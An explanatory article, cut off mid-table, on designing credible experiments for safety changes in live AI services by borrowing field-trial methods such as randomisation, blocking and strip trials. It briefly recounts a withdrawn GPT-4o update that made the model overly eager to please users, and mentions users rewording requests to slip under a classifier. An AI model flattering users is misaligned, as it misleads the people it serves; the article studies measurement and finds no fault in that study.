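# Running credible experiments on safety changes in live AI services, using methods from on-farm trials

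## Safety changes in live AI services and the logic of a field trial

Companies that run chatbots and other AI services often change their safeguards, which are the measures meant to keep those services from doing harm. A safeguard might be a retrained model, a filter on requests or a limit on use. Often a company makes a whole-deployment change, which reaches all users at about the same time and leaves nobody on the old version. If reports of harm fall the next month, the company cannot tell how much of the fall came from the safeguard and how much from a school holiday, a news story or a shift in who was using the service.

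Agricultural researchers faced this problem long before AI services existed. Soil varies across a field, seasons differ, and a farmer who tries a new fertiliser still needs to bring in a crop. In the 1920s researchers began to design field layouts that separate the fertiliser's effect from the soil's. Much of that work applies to live AI services, though some of it must be adapted.

### Safeguards and how they reach users

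OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protection in layers: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Changes to a live service are usually more specific. A safety-trained model update alters the model through further training. A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or replies and blocks or reroutes the risky ones. A system prompt is text that the company places ahead of every conversation, and rewriting it changes the model's behaviour without retraining. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record one such rewrite in January 2026, though it was meant to make the tone more conversational and had little to do with safety.

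Other safety changes limit usage. In the teenage version of ChatGPT, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), a reminder to take a break appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set "Quiet Hours" when the service is unavailable. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that users who ask for material that sexualises children get a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension.

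These measures overlap. A classifier behind a well-trained model has less to catch than it would behind a poorly trained one, so any estimate of the classifier's effect holds only for the mix of safeguards running at the time.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how OpenAI releases model updates. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please. The company runs offline evaluations on a candidate model, using sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which the company internally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users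 the new model while the rest keep the old one. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use, and releases the update to everyone if the results look good.

The full release of the GPT-4o update took two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, rewrote the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

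Of these steps, only the A/B test is designed in a way that can show what a safeguard does. It has two arms (the versions under comparison), and the users who stay on the old model are a concurrent control, a comparison group that the company observes over the same days as the group with the change. But OpenAI's test measured whether people liked the model, not whether it harmed them. After the full release, no control group remained. The Sunday rewrite and the Monday rollback then came close together and apparently reached everyone, so the company could not have separated their effects by counting later complaints.

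Launches in 2026 have also gone to whole groups at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August, announces that the company automatically gives the protected version to anyone its system estimates to be under 18. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to start adding violence safeguards across the whole service within weeks.

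Some powerful new models are released more slowly. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026) relayed a report that the US government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, with officials approving customers one by one. People still waiting for access during a slow release can serve as a control group. In this case they would be a poor one, because customers whom officials have vetted probably cause less harm than the general public under any version of the model.

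### What it means for a safeguard to have an effect

The causal effect of a safeguard is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, to the same people over the same period. Suppose a service records 12 harmful conversations per 100,000 in March, adds a classifier on 1 April, and records 9 per 100,000 in April. The rate fell by 3, but if it would have fallen to 10 without the classifier, the classifier's effect was a reduction of only 1. No one can observe what the April rate would have been without the classifier.

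The notation that statisticians use for this comes from a 1923 Polish paper about crop varieties, which appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). Splawa-Neyman, better known as Jerzy Neyman, gave every plot in a field a list of potential yields, one for each variety that might grow there. In a safeguard experiment, the equivalent of a plot is an experimental unit, the smallest thing that can go into one arm or another independently of the rest, such as a user, an organisation or an hour of traffic. Each unit's list has two entries. Y(1) is the harm the unit would produce with the safeguard, and Y(0) is the harm it would produce without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all the units. An experimenter can observe only one of the two values for any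 unit.

Neyman illustrated the difficulty with urns. Each variety has an urn containing one ball per plot, marked with that variety's yield on that plot. When a ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, so only one variety's yield can be observed on each plot. If the balls are drawn at random, the expected difference between the two observed averages still equals the difference between the two true averages. In the same way, a randomly chosen comparison group can stand in for the world without the safeguard. It can't show what would have happened to any particular user, but it gives the right difference on average.

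The margin of error, however, cannot be calculated exactly. Neyman's formula for it includes the correlation between the two potential yields of the same plot, which is unknown because nobody can observe both yields. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which can overstate the uncertainty. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore describes the estimate as unbiased and its confidence interval as conservative.

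The definition does not require an experiment. In 1974 the American statistician Donald Rubin applied it to data from outside randomised trials, where the missing half is just as well defined but much harder to fill in. Neyman was doubtful about extending it to such data, as Rubin recalls in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014).

### Two treatments on one small field

A farmer comparing a new fertiliser with the old one faces several difficulties. Soil is uneven, even where it looks uniform. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, cites an acre of wheat at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. In 1910 two researchers at the station chose the acre because it looked even, treated all of it alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Yields still ranged from about 27 to about 37 bushels per acre. This kind of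 test is called a uniformity trial, and its online equivalent is an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. The farmer also has only one season at a time, and next year's weather will be different. The machinery is coarse, since a spreader treats everything in its path. And because the farmer depends on the harvest for a living, the trial has to fit around ordinary work.

Ronald Fisher, a mathematician who joined Rothamsted in 1919, answered with replication, randomisation and local control, which is now usually called blocking. He brought the three together in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). In a later note on that paper, he explained that experimenters had been confusing the aim of making a comparison more precise with the aim of knowing how precise it is.

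A hypothetical example shows what each principle does. A field has eight plots in a row which, under the old fertiliser, would yield 28, 29, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36 and 37 bushels per acre from west to east. The new fertiliser adds exactly 2 bushels per acre everywhere, but the farmer does not know this. The obvious trial is to use the new fertiliser on one half of the field and the old on the other. If the eastern half gets the new fertiliser, it averages 37 bushels against 30 in the west, an apparent gain of 7, of which 5 come from the difference in soil. If the western half gets it instead, the new fertiliser appears to reduce the yield by 3 bushels.

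Replication means applying each treatment independently to several plots. The half-and-half trial has no replicates. Cutting each half into four and weighing the crop from each piece separately would not create any, because a single decision assigned the treatment to all four. The farmer has one difference and no measure of chance variation to compare it with. Fisher's 1926 example was an acre with manure that yields 10 per cent more than a similar acre without. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) explains the reasoning. To learn from experience alone how large a gap chance produces one year in twenty, the farmer would need about 500 years of records. Ten years would be enough for a farmer who trusts the standard theory of errors. If those years gave a standard error of 3 per cent, a gap above roughly 6.7 per cent would count as significant. Fisher removed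 the need for past records by estimating the error from the trial itself, using replicates in random positions.

Randomisation means using a coin toss or a random number to decide which plot gets which treatment. Neyman's urn model assumed a random draw, and Fisher wanted experimenters actually to make one. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) notes that Neyman ranked this among Fisher's most valuable achievements, although the two later fell out over how to test the results. On the invented field there are 70 ways to choose four plots out of eight for the new fertiliser, and the apparent gain averaged over all 70 is exactly 2 bushels, the true effect, so the method is unbiased. It is not yet much use, though, because an unlucky draw can still give 7 or −3, and the typical error (the standard deviation over the 70 layouts) is about 2.2 bushels, which is larger than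 the effect itself.

The farmer can deal with this by blocking, which means grouping similar units and including every arm in each group. Uniformity trials had shown that neighbouring plots resemble each other more than distant ones do, so the farmer pairs neighbours as blocks, 28 with 29, 31 with 32 and so on, and flips a coin within each pair. The slope in fertility is now almost entirely between blocks, so it has little effect on comparisons within them. On the same eight plots, every pair shows a gain of either 1 or 3 bushels, and the typical error of the average drops from 2.2 to 0.5. If the coin flips produce gains of 3, 1, 3 and 3, the farmer's estimate is 2.5 bushels, with a standard error of 0.5 calculated from the scatter among the four gains. The estimate is half a bushel too high, which is about the size of error that the standard error implies.

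Fisher argued that when a field trial adds replicates, the extra unevenness in the soil falls between blocks and so does not affect comparisons within them. He was answering the objection that more replicates need more land, and that more land means more uneven soil. An AI company could do the same with organisations by pairing those with similar past rates of harmful requests, flipping a coin in each pair to decide which one gets the safety change, and adding pairs until the estimate is precise enough.

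Random assignment also guards against problems nobody foresaw. *Experimenting on the farm* (Tanner, Jones and Verhoeven, 2023) describes a field where pests damage one area partway through a trial. If each treatment has only one plot, most of the damage may fall on one treatment, but with eight replicates in random order, both treatments get a similar share. A new trick for getting round an AI service's safeguards would affect a test much as the pests do if it spread among some users halfway through.

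The randomised trial met resistance early on. Berry, in *The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design*, traces it to British farm science of the 1920s and 1930s. William Gosset, the brewery statistician who published as "Student", defended systematic layouts to the end of his life. Speed raises a problem that is more serious for present purposes, which is that the error within a single trial is often far smaller than the variation from year to year and place to place. An AI company that runs a flawless two-week test gets a trustworthy margin of error for those two weeks, but that margin does not cover what happens when the school term starts or the next model comes out.

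### Research stations and working farms

Partly for that reason, agronomists use more than one kind of trial. On a research station, scientists control the management, and the plots are small and fairly alike. On working farms, the land varies more and each farmer does things differently. *On-Farm Trials* (1998), a set of statistical guidelines, classifies farm trials by who designs them and who manages them. Researchers may do both, in which case the field is in effect part of the station. In other trials, researchers do the design and the farmer does the management, or the farmer does both.

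A station trial can detect a small difference cheaply, but only under station conditions. According to the guidelines, the first reason for moving trials onto farms was to find out whether conclusions held more widely. Bramley, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Did someone say “farmer-centric”?*, add that a farm trial uses the farmer's equipment at the scale at which the farmer makes decisions. They describe a 96-hectare cereal field in South Australia whose low-lying parts have poor soil and become waterlogged in wet years. A few small plots in one corner would be a poor guide to managing the rest of the field.

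*On-Farm Trials* argues on statistical grounds that farm plots need not be large. For a given area, many small plots normally give more precision than a few big ones, unless treatments affect neighbouring plots. The paper also favours more farms with one replicate each over fewer farms with several. With only one replicate per farm, however, researchers cannot tell whether a treatment really worked differently on one farm or only appeared to by chance, so the paper suggests having each farmer repeat one treatment.

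AI companies also run both kinds of trial. Offline evaluations are like research-station trials, and so is replay, in which a company feeds logged conversations to a new model version and examines replies that no user sees. A live A/B test is like an on-farm trial. The 2025 GPT-4o update did well in most of its offline evaluations but had problems in use. Agronomists run on-farm trials to find this kind of discrepancy. Small live tests can miss problems too, as the one for this update did. Tanner and colleagues suggest starting a major change with a small pilot and, if it shows promise, repeating it with more replicates and larger plots. Their firmest rule, which many software releases would break, is "Never adopt a new whole-farm practice based on an unreplicated test."

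Most parts of a farm trial have a counterpart in an AI service, and every match is weak somewhere.

| On the farm | In an AI service | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Field: the land under trial | The live service and its users during the test | Land stays put; users come, go and change their behaviour in response to the safeguard. |
| Strip: a long plot one or more machine passes wide | A slice of live traffic that the company can switch as a whole | One person can turn up in several slices. |
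| Block: neighbouring plots with similar soil | Similar users, uses or periods, with every arm present | Nearness is a good guide to similar soil; no single measure does that job for users. |
| Small plot: a closely controlled unit, repeated many times | A replayed conversation or a small live group | In a replay, the logged user cannot react to the new reply. |
| Border row: a plot edge that the harvest count leaves out | Traffic that the analysis leaves out because both arms may have affected it | Spray drifts a short way; a trick posted online can reach any user in any arm. |
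| Yield monitor: a sensor on the harvester, off by 7 per cent or more | A grader: a person or model that labels conversations as harmful or acceptable under written rules | A grader sees only the conversation, and much of the harm happens after it ends. |

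## What before-and-after comparisons can show when everyone gets the change

When a company makes a change across its whole deployment, the one obvious comparison is between the rates of harm before and after it. A farmer who spread a new fertiliser on every field would likewise have only last year's harvest to compare with this year's.

### What goes into the difference

The measured rate can move between the two periods for four reasons. The safeguard may have worked. The users, or what they use the service for, may have drifted. The company may have made other changes at about the same time, or it may have changed the way it counts harm. So:

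*after − before = safeguard's effect + drift + other changes + change in measurement*

Sampling error comes on top, because companies usually grade only some of their conversations.

The four terms add up exactly to the whole difference if each is the change in the rate at one step in a chain. The chain starts with March's users, the old service and the old grader. The first term, drift, is the effect of replacing March's users with April's. The other three are the effects of switching on the safeguard, then making the other changes, then bringing in the new grader. The order matters when safeguards overlap, as a classifier and a model update do, because whichever comes later in the chain is credited with less of the difference.

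The invented figures below are harmful conversations per 100,000.

| What really happened | Safeguard | Drift | Other changes | Measurement | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard worked and nothing else moved | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12, then 9 |
| The safeguard did nothing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 12, then 9 |
| The safeguard worked, but the effect is hidden | −4 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 12, then 12 |
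| The safeguard worked, but seems to have done harm | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 | 12, then 14 |

The company sees only the last column, so it cannot tell the useless safeguard from the one that prevented three harmful conversations. The useless one might only appear to work because of a school holiday, a rewritten system prompt and a grader that misses more than the old one did. In the hidden case, a new way to get round safeguards could have added two harmful conversations, while a more sensitive grader found two that the old one would have missed.

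When harm is rare, a small change in the grader can greatly change the reported rate of harm. Suppose 10 conversations in every 100,000 are harmful and the grader catches all of them, but it also flags one harmless conversation in every 10,000. It will report about 20 per 100,000. If an update to the grader halves the false alarms, the reported rate will drop to about 15. That looks like a 25 per cent improvement in safety, even though just as many conversations are harmful.

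### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives before-and-after figures for an update to ChatGPT's default model. The company had trained the model to respond better to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It estimated that replies falling short of its own standards were 65 to 80 per cent less common in live traffic than under the 15 August version. It also reported two sets of test results.

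| Subject | Live traffic: fall in undesired replies since August | Hard test conversations: undesired replies, August and October versions | Clinicians' grades: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73%, then 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23%, then 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50%, then 3% | 42% |

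Only the live figures concern real users, and they combine all four terms of the sum. Besides introducing the new model, OpenAI had widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It credited the fall for self-harm to the "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. It described no group of users who stayed on the old version over the same weeks. August and October also differ in ways unrelated to OpenAI, since many students are on holiday in August and at school in October. OpenAI cautioned that its measuring tools were still changing, so later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

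One advantage of the mental health figure is that it appears to be a share of the challenging conversations on that subject, so a change in their number would not affect it much. It could still shift if those conversations became more or less difficult.

The live figures indicate that, by OpenAI's own definitions, the service as a whole gave fewer undesired replies in October than in August. They don't show how much of the drop came from the new model, and they don't include the underlying rates or any margin of error.

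The tests on hard conversations isolate the effect of the model change much better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the August version and for the version that replaced it on 3 October. The mental health and emotional reliance tests did not exist in August, so the company later ran them on the old version too. The same kind of test was used for both versions, so neither changes among users nor the new hotlines can explain the gap. The comparison also shows side effects. On a set of factual questions, the October version gave made-up answers slightly more often (52 per cent against 49).

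These tests favour the new model because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models are equally good overall but fail on different prompts, a test made of prompts that the old model failed will make the new one look better. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the grader's preferences. A rise from 27 to 92 per cent is hard to explain by these effects alone, but OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

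Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies, using GPT-4o as the older model. Their grades support the claim that the new model was better than GPT-4o. The 65 per cent figure is relative to the August version of GPT-5, so the clinicians' lower figure of 39 per cent neither confirms nor contradicts it. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### How much rates move under one model

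OpenAI has published some evidence on the size of the drift term. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and measured each change as a ratio, so a doubling and a halving both count as a factor of two.

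Part of the analysis compared how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied while one model was in service with how much they changed from that model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, someone comparing rates before and after a release could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the release. A very large jump is more likely to be related to the model.

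Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the variation within a deployment includes some of the "other changes" in the sum as well as drift.

Chance probably contributes too. The sample for the original GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,500 a week. At the measured rate of 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000, it would contain less than one case a week on average. A rate based on so few cases will vary a lot even if nothing has changed.

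A different comparison in the paper comes closer to measuring drift alone. The researchers replayed logged conversations through GPT-5.4, some from that model's own period and others from the time of GPT-5.2, two or three months earlier. The model and its surroundings were the same both times, so any difference in misbehaviour came from the conversations. In the worst of the 20 categories it was a factor of about 2.5. (Even this isn't quite pure, because the older conversations contain GPT-5.2's earlier replies.)

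That gives a rough scale for judging the October 2025 figures. A 65 per cent fall is a reduction by a factor of 2.9, and an 80 per cent fall is a reduction by a factor of 5. If drift in 2025 was of similar size, it is unlikely to explain either fall by itself, though it could have made both look much larger or smaller. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the rerouting introduced with it.

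The paper also describes a measurement error. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 267.7. The rate under GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so fabrication rose by a fifth between the two models, whereas the wrong figure would have made it seem to more than quadruple. Separately, OpenAI had changed its graders since the first GPT-5 safety report, so it recalculated the old scores to make them comparable. Any company that keeps its logs can do the same, and regrading a sample of old conversations with the new grader removes most of the measurement term.

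This study gives reason to trust hard test prompts less. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the live rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Tests made from prompts that earlier models had handled badly got the direction of the change right in 7 of the 13, about as often as guessing would.

### Fixed prompts and ChatGPT's teen mode

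Outside auditors usually cannot see a company's traffic, but they can send the same messages before and after a change and compare the replies. Because the auditors send all the messages, changes among the service's users do not affect the comparison. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports one such audit. The institute, which belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media, was already testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced its teen version on 18 August 2026. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

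Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. The share that offered any resource at all fell from 77 to 74 per cent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. If each prompt is treated as an independent trial, the drop in replies naming a hotline is roughly a little more than two standard errors, and the drop in replies offering any resource is small enough to be easily explained by chance.

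The change was much larger for some topics. After the launch, the share of replies that included a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for the depression prompts and rose from 4 to 58 per cent for the substance use prompts. Swings this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so something in ChatGPT must have changed.

As the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges, one test window followed the other, so the audit cannot separate the effects of the teen settings from those of any change in the underlying model over the same weeks. OpenAI also introduced the features gradually, and alerts to parents about eating disorders started only on 10 September, in the middle of the second window. The institute did not check how often its graders agreed with each other.

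Some of the tests also have little replication. In the standard crisis tests, one account received 990 prompts before the launch and another received 450 afterwards, and each produced two alerts to the parent. If alerts depend on an account's history, as the institute suspects, the hundreds of prompts in each window amount to one replicate, just as a half-field is one replicate even if the farmer weighs its pieces separately.

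OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both results could be true. A school term was beginning, and more teenagers may have raised subjects that bring up a hotline. OpenAI may also have been counting hotlines that the app displays separately from the model's reply. The auditors held the questions constant and OpenAI did not, so the auditors' figure better measures how ChatGPT answers a given message, while OpenAI's better measures what teenagers saw.

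Auditors could avoid the problem of timing by testing both versions at once. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, did this with simulated teenagers. Across 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations, the chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the safety criteria without a system prompt about teenage users and 24.9 per cent with one. A model update or school holiday cannot explain that gap. But when a simulated teenager pushed back against an answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in the conversations without the prompt. Real teenagers push back too, and the safeguard may change how often they do. A test with a fixed script misses that part of the effect, and it cannot show how often dangerous conversations come up.

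### The public record on randomised tests

A randomised test in the live service would deal with both problems. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published one for a safeguard. Companies may have run such tests privately, and they have the means to do so. During the teen-mode audit, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about hearing voices to ask which of two replies the user preferred, as part of a test of a new version.

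The closest published studies took place outside the companies' own services. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes work by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 made the students perform worse when they later worked without help, and a version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. The instruction to give hints is effectively a safeguard, although the harm it reduces is lost learning.

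For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers recruited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or not. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of six outcomes, including the toxicity of later comments. The chatbot was the treatment, and the harm occurred on Reddit. The control group was still useful because people chosen for bad behaviour often behave somewhat better later without any help, and a before-and-after comparison would have credited the chatbot with that improvement.

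*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flags flattery, overconfidence and other problems in a chatbot's replies. In a two-week field study with 45 frequent users, nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this awareness did not necessarily change their behaviour. A company that judged a warning label by a survey could easily overestimate the label's effect on behaviour.

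### Comparisons without random assignment

When a change was not randomised, analysts can still look for a better substitute for the missing control group than last month's traffic, but each method relies on an assumption that cannot be fully tested with the data. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) call an effect identifiable if its size can be determined from the data and the stated assumptions. If it cannot, more data will not help. They give the example of a grader that favours long replies, where grading more conversations makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias in place. They also describe a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, which then seems to perform worse. Similarly, if a company reroutes its most sensitive conversations to a safer model, that model may have a worse record than the original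 because it handles the harder cases.

An interrupted time series uses many periods before the change instead of one. The analyst fits a trend to them, extends it past the change and measures how far the actual rate departs from it. Suppose harm had been falling by 0.5 per 100,000 each week, from 15.5 to 12.0 over eight weeks, and averaged 9.75 over the four weeks after the safeguard arrived. Comparing the averages gives a fall of 4. But the old trend would have brought the average down to 10.75 anyway, so the estimated effect of the safeguard is a fall of 1. This assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time as the change. The second assumption would fail for the GPT-4o rewrite and rollback of April 2025, which were a day apart.

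Difference-in-differences compares the group that got the change with a group that didn't. Many launches leave such a comparison group because they cover only one kind of user, as ChatGPT for Teens did. The analyst subtracts the change among adults from the change among teenagers. If harm fell from 20 to 14 among teenagers and from 10 to 8 among adults, the estimated effect is a reduction of 4. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, with harm falling by the same amount, 2, in each. If harm would instead have fallen by the same proportion, a fifth, it would have reached 16 among teenagers without the safeguard, and the safeguard's effect was a reduction of only 2.

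The assumption is shaky for a teen launch in late August because the start of school affects teenagers' conversations far more than adults'. It would be safer in an audit with fixed prompts. If the institute had sent its 201 crisis prompts to adult accounts in both windows, a similar drop in hotline mentions there would have suggested that the underlying model, rather than the teen settings, was the cause.

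When no single untouched group makes a good comparison, a mixture of several sometimes does. In the synthetic control method, the analyst weights the groups so that the mixture matches the treated group's history. Suppose a company introduces a classifier in a country where the rate of harm is 12. Two other countries have rates of 10 and 15, which average 12 when weighted 60 per cent and 40 per cent. Afterwards their rates fall to 9 and 12, so the treated country's predicted rate without the classifier is 10.2. If its actual rate is 9, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.2.

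The analyst has to assume that a mixture which tracked the country before the change would have kept tracking it without the change. A match over two years gives some support for this, but a match over one month gives none. To check the result, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had received the classifier. If several of them show gaps as large as 1.2, the original gap is little evidence that the classifier had an effect.

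A threshold allows another kind of comparison, even when the whole service has the safeguard. Suppose a classifier reroutes every conversation that scores 0.80 or more to a safer model. Conversations at 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly the same, but only those at 0.81 are rerouted. Comparing outcomes just above and below the threshold is a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that users cannot control which side they land on. Users who reword a request until it gets through violate the second assumption, and an unusually large number of conversations just below 0.80 would be a sign of this. The outcome also has to mean the same thing on both sides. If the classifier blocks requests outright, there are no harmful replies above the threshold by definition, so a better outcome would be whether the user makes another dangerous request that week.

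OpenAI's age prediction might allow a comparison of this type, between accounts that the system just barely does and doesn't treat as under 18, but the result would be hard to interpret. Fried reports that the system can take up to two weeks to decide and that users get some added protection in the meantime, so accounts on either side of the cutoff would differ by less than the full set of teen protections. The result would also apply only to users whose age is hard to guess, so it would be of little use for judging the effect on 13-year-olds whose writing makes their age clear.

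### The farmer's single strip

Farmers face a similar problem, because many will treat one strip and see how it does but won't lay out a replicated trial during planting. Cho, Guinness, Kharel and colleagues (2021), in *Proposed Method for Statistical Analysis of On-Farm Single Strip Treatment Trials*, asked how much farmers can learn from a single strip if the harvester records the yield every second.

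The researchers worked with six fields on two farms in New York State. Each field had one long strip with extra nitrogen, and they marked out a control strip 10 metres away on either side. Using five to seven years of earlier yield records, they sorted the ground into four zones, according to whether it usually yielded more or less than the farm's average and whether it did so reliably. Their statistical model then estimated the effect of nitrogen in each zone, allowing for each spot's past yield and position in the field.

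In one field, past yields were essential for interpreting the result. The nitrogen strip there produced 0.26 tonnes per hectare more than the control strips, but it ran through the middle of the field, where yields had been highest for years. In a simple comparison, the effect of the better soil would have looked like an effect of the nitrogen.

The team then compared ways of handling the similarity between neighbouring points. Treating thousands of yield readings as independent made the standard errors too small in all six fields. Using the similarity between neighbours to estimate the effect itself made the estimate unstable. In one zone of one field, nitrogen seemed to reduce the yield by 0.23 tonnes per hectare under the simpler method and to raise it by 0.45 under the spatial method. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler method for estimating the effect and the spatial method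 for its margin of error. An earlier Australian study, by Lawes and Bramley, had found little difference between spatial and ordinary analysis, and Cho and colleagues suggest that their own use of yield history may explain the disagreement.

The reasons for using a single strip are mainly practical. A field may have room for only three or four blocks, which gives a replicated trial little power to detect an effect, and harvesting strip by strip takes time during the farmer's busiest season. Srinivasagan, Ramos Tanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Strip Spatial Evaluation Approach for Easier, More Meaningful On-Farm Research*, point out that one wide strip needs little space and does not slow the harvest. The analysis also shows where in the field a treatment works. In their example, it gave high confidence in a gain of at least 0.75 tons per acre on the most productive and consistent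 ground, and no sign of a benefit in two other zones.

However, the farmer has made only one assignment. If an old track or a buried drain runs along the strip, its effect looks exactly like the effect of nitrogen. A spatial model can allow for soil that changes gradually across a field, but not for something that begins and ends at the edges of the strip. The New York researchers also placed the strips so that each would cross at least two zones, rather than at random.

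An AI company that switches its whole service at once has a weaker comparison than this farmer, who can compare the treated strip with untreated ground beside it in the same season. Adding a safeguard in only one country or product would be closer to what the farmer did. The warning about standard errors also applies to AI companies. A company may grade a million conversations after a launch, but a news story or a new system prompt affects many of them at once, so a margin of error that treats them as independent will be far too narrow.

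Years of logs can serve as the yield records, provided the company can regrade them consistently. Cho and colleagues advise farmers without such records to use randomisation, replication and blocking instead. Srinivasagan and colleagues recommend that even farmers who have them put strips in as many fields as possible and wait for similar results over several years before changing how they farm.

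## Strip designs and the order in which groups are switched

In a replicated strip trial, a farmer repeats the single strip several times across the field, with ordinary strips in between. This requires no special machinery, and it lets the farmer estimate a margin of error, which isn't possible with only one strip. An AI company can divide its traffic in much the same way, after deciding what to use as a strip and in what order to switch the strips.

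### How a strip trial works

Under the Iowa Soybean Association's *Guide to On-Farm Replicated Strip Trials*, the farmer compares only two or three treatments, because wide machines leave room for few strips. Each strip runs the length of the field and is one pass of the planter or sprayer wide, or sometimes more. Strips that long cross both good and bad soil, so every treatment gets a similar mixture. The farmer groups neighbouring strips into at least four blocks and randomises the order of treatments within each block. Seed variety, planting date and everything else stay the same throughout.

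At harvest, a yield monitor takes readings along each strip. Analysts discard the readings from the ends, where machines turn and the flow of grain has not settled, and average the rest into one figure per strip. Two treatments with six replicates give 12 figures, even if the monitor took thousands of readings.

To judge the result, analysts can use a randomisation test. They randomly swap the treatment labels within pairs of strips thousands of times and count how often this gives a difference at least as large as the real one. *On-Farm Replicated Strip Trials* (Kyveryga, Mueller and Mueller, 2018) describes two fungicide trials. In one, the treated strips yielded 3.1 bushels per acre more than the others, but chance would produce a gap at least that large 36 per cent of the time. In the other, the gain was only 2.3 bushels per acre, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only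 10 per cent of the time. The smaller gain is better evidence of a real effect because the difference between treated and untreated strips varied less from pair to pair in that trial.

Four replicates are a bare minimum for this test. With four pairs, there are only 16 ways to label the strips, so even if the treated strip does better in every pair, a result that one-sided (in either direction) would occur by chance 2 times in 16, or 12.5 per cent of the time. With six pairs, it would occur 2 times in 64, or about 3 per cent of the time.

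Repeated strips are still much safer than a field split in two. *Establishing the precision and robustness of farmers' crop experiments*, by Marchant, Rudolph and colleagues, examined six experiments on British farms and found that repeated strips could measure a treatment's effect on cereal yields with a standard error below 0.1 tonnes per hectare. In split fields, the treatment's effect was hard to distinguish from a trend or a sudden break in the soil.

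### The machine width of an AI service

On a farm, the width of the machine sets the width of the strip. The equivalent in an AI service is the finest level at which the serving system can switch a safeguard. Software can look up a classifier's threshold separately for every message, but a safeguard that an organisation's administrator controls changes for everyone in the organisation at once. A company can choose an experimental unit coarser than the level at which it can switch the safeguard, but not finer.

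| Unit | Gains | Risks |
|---|---|---|
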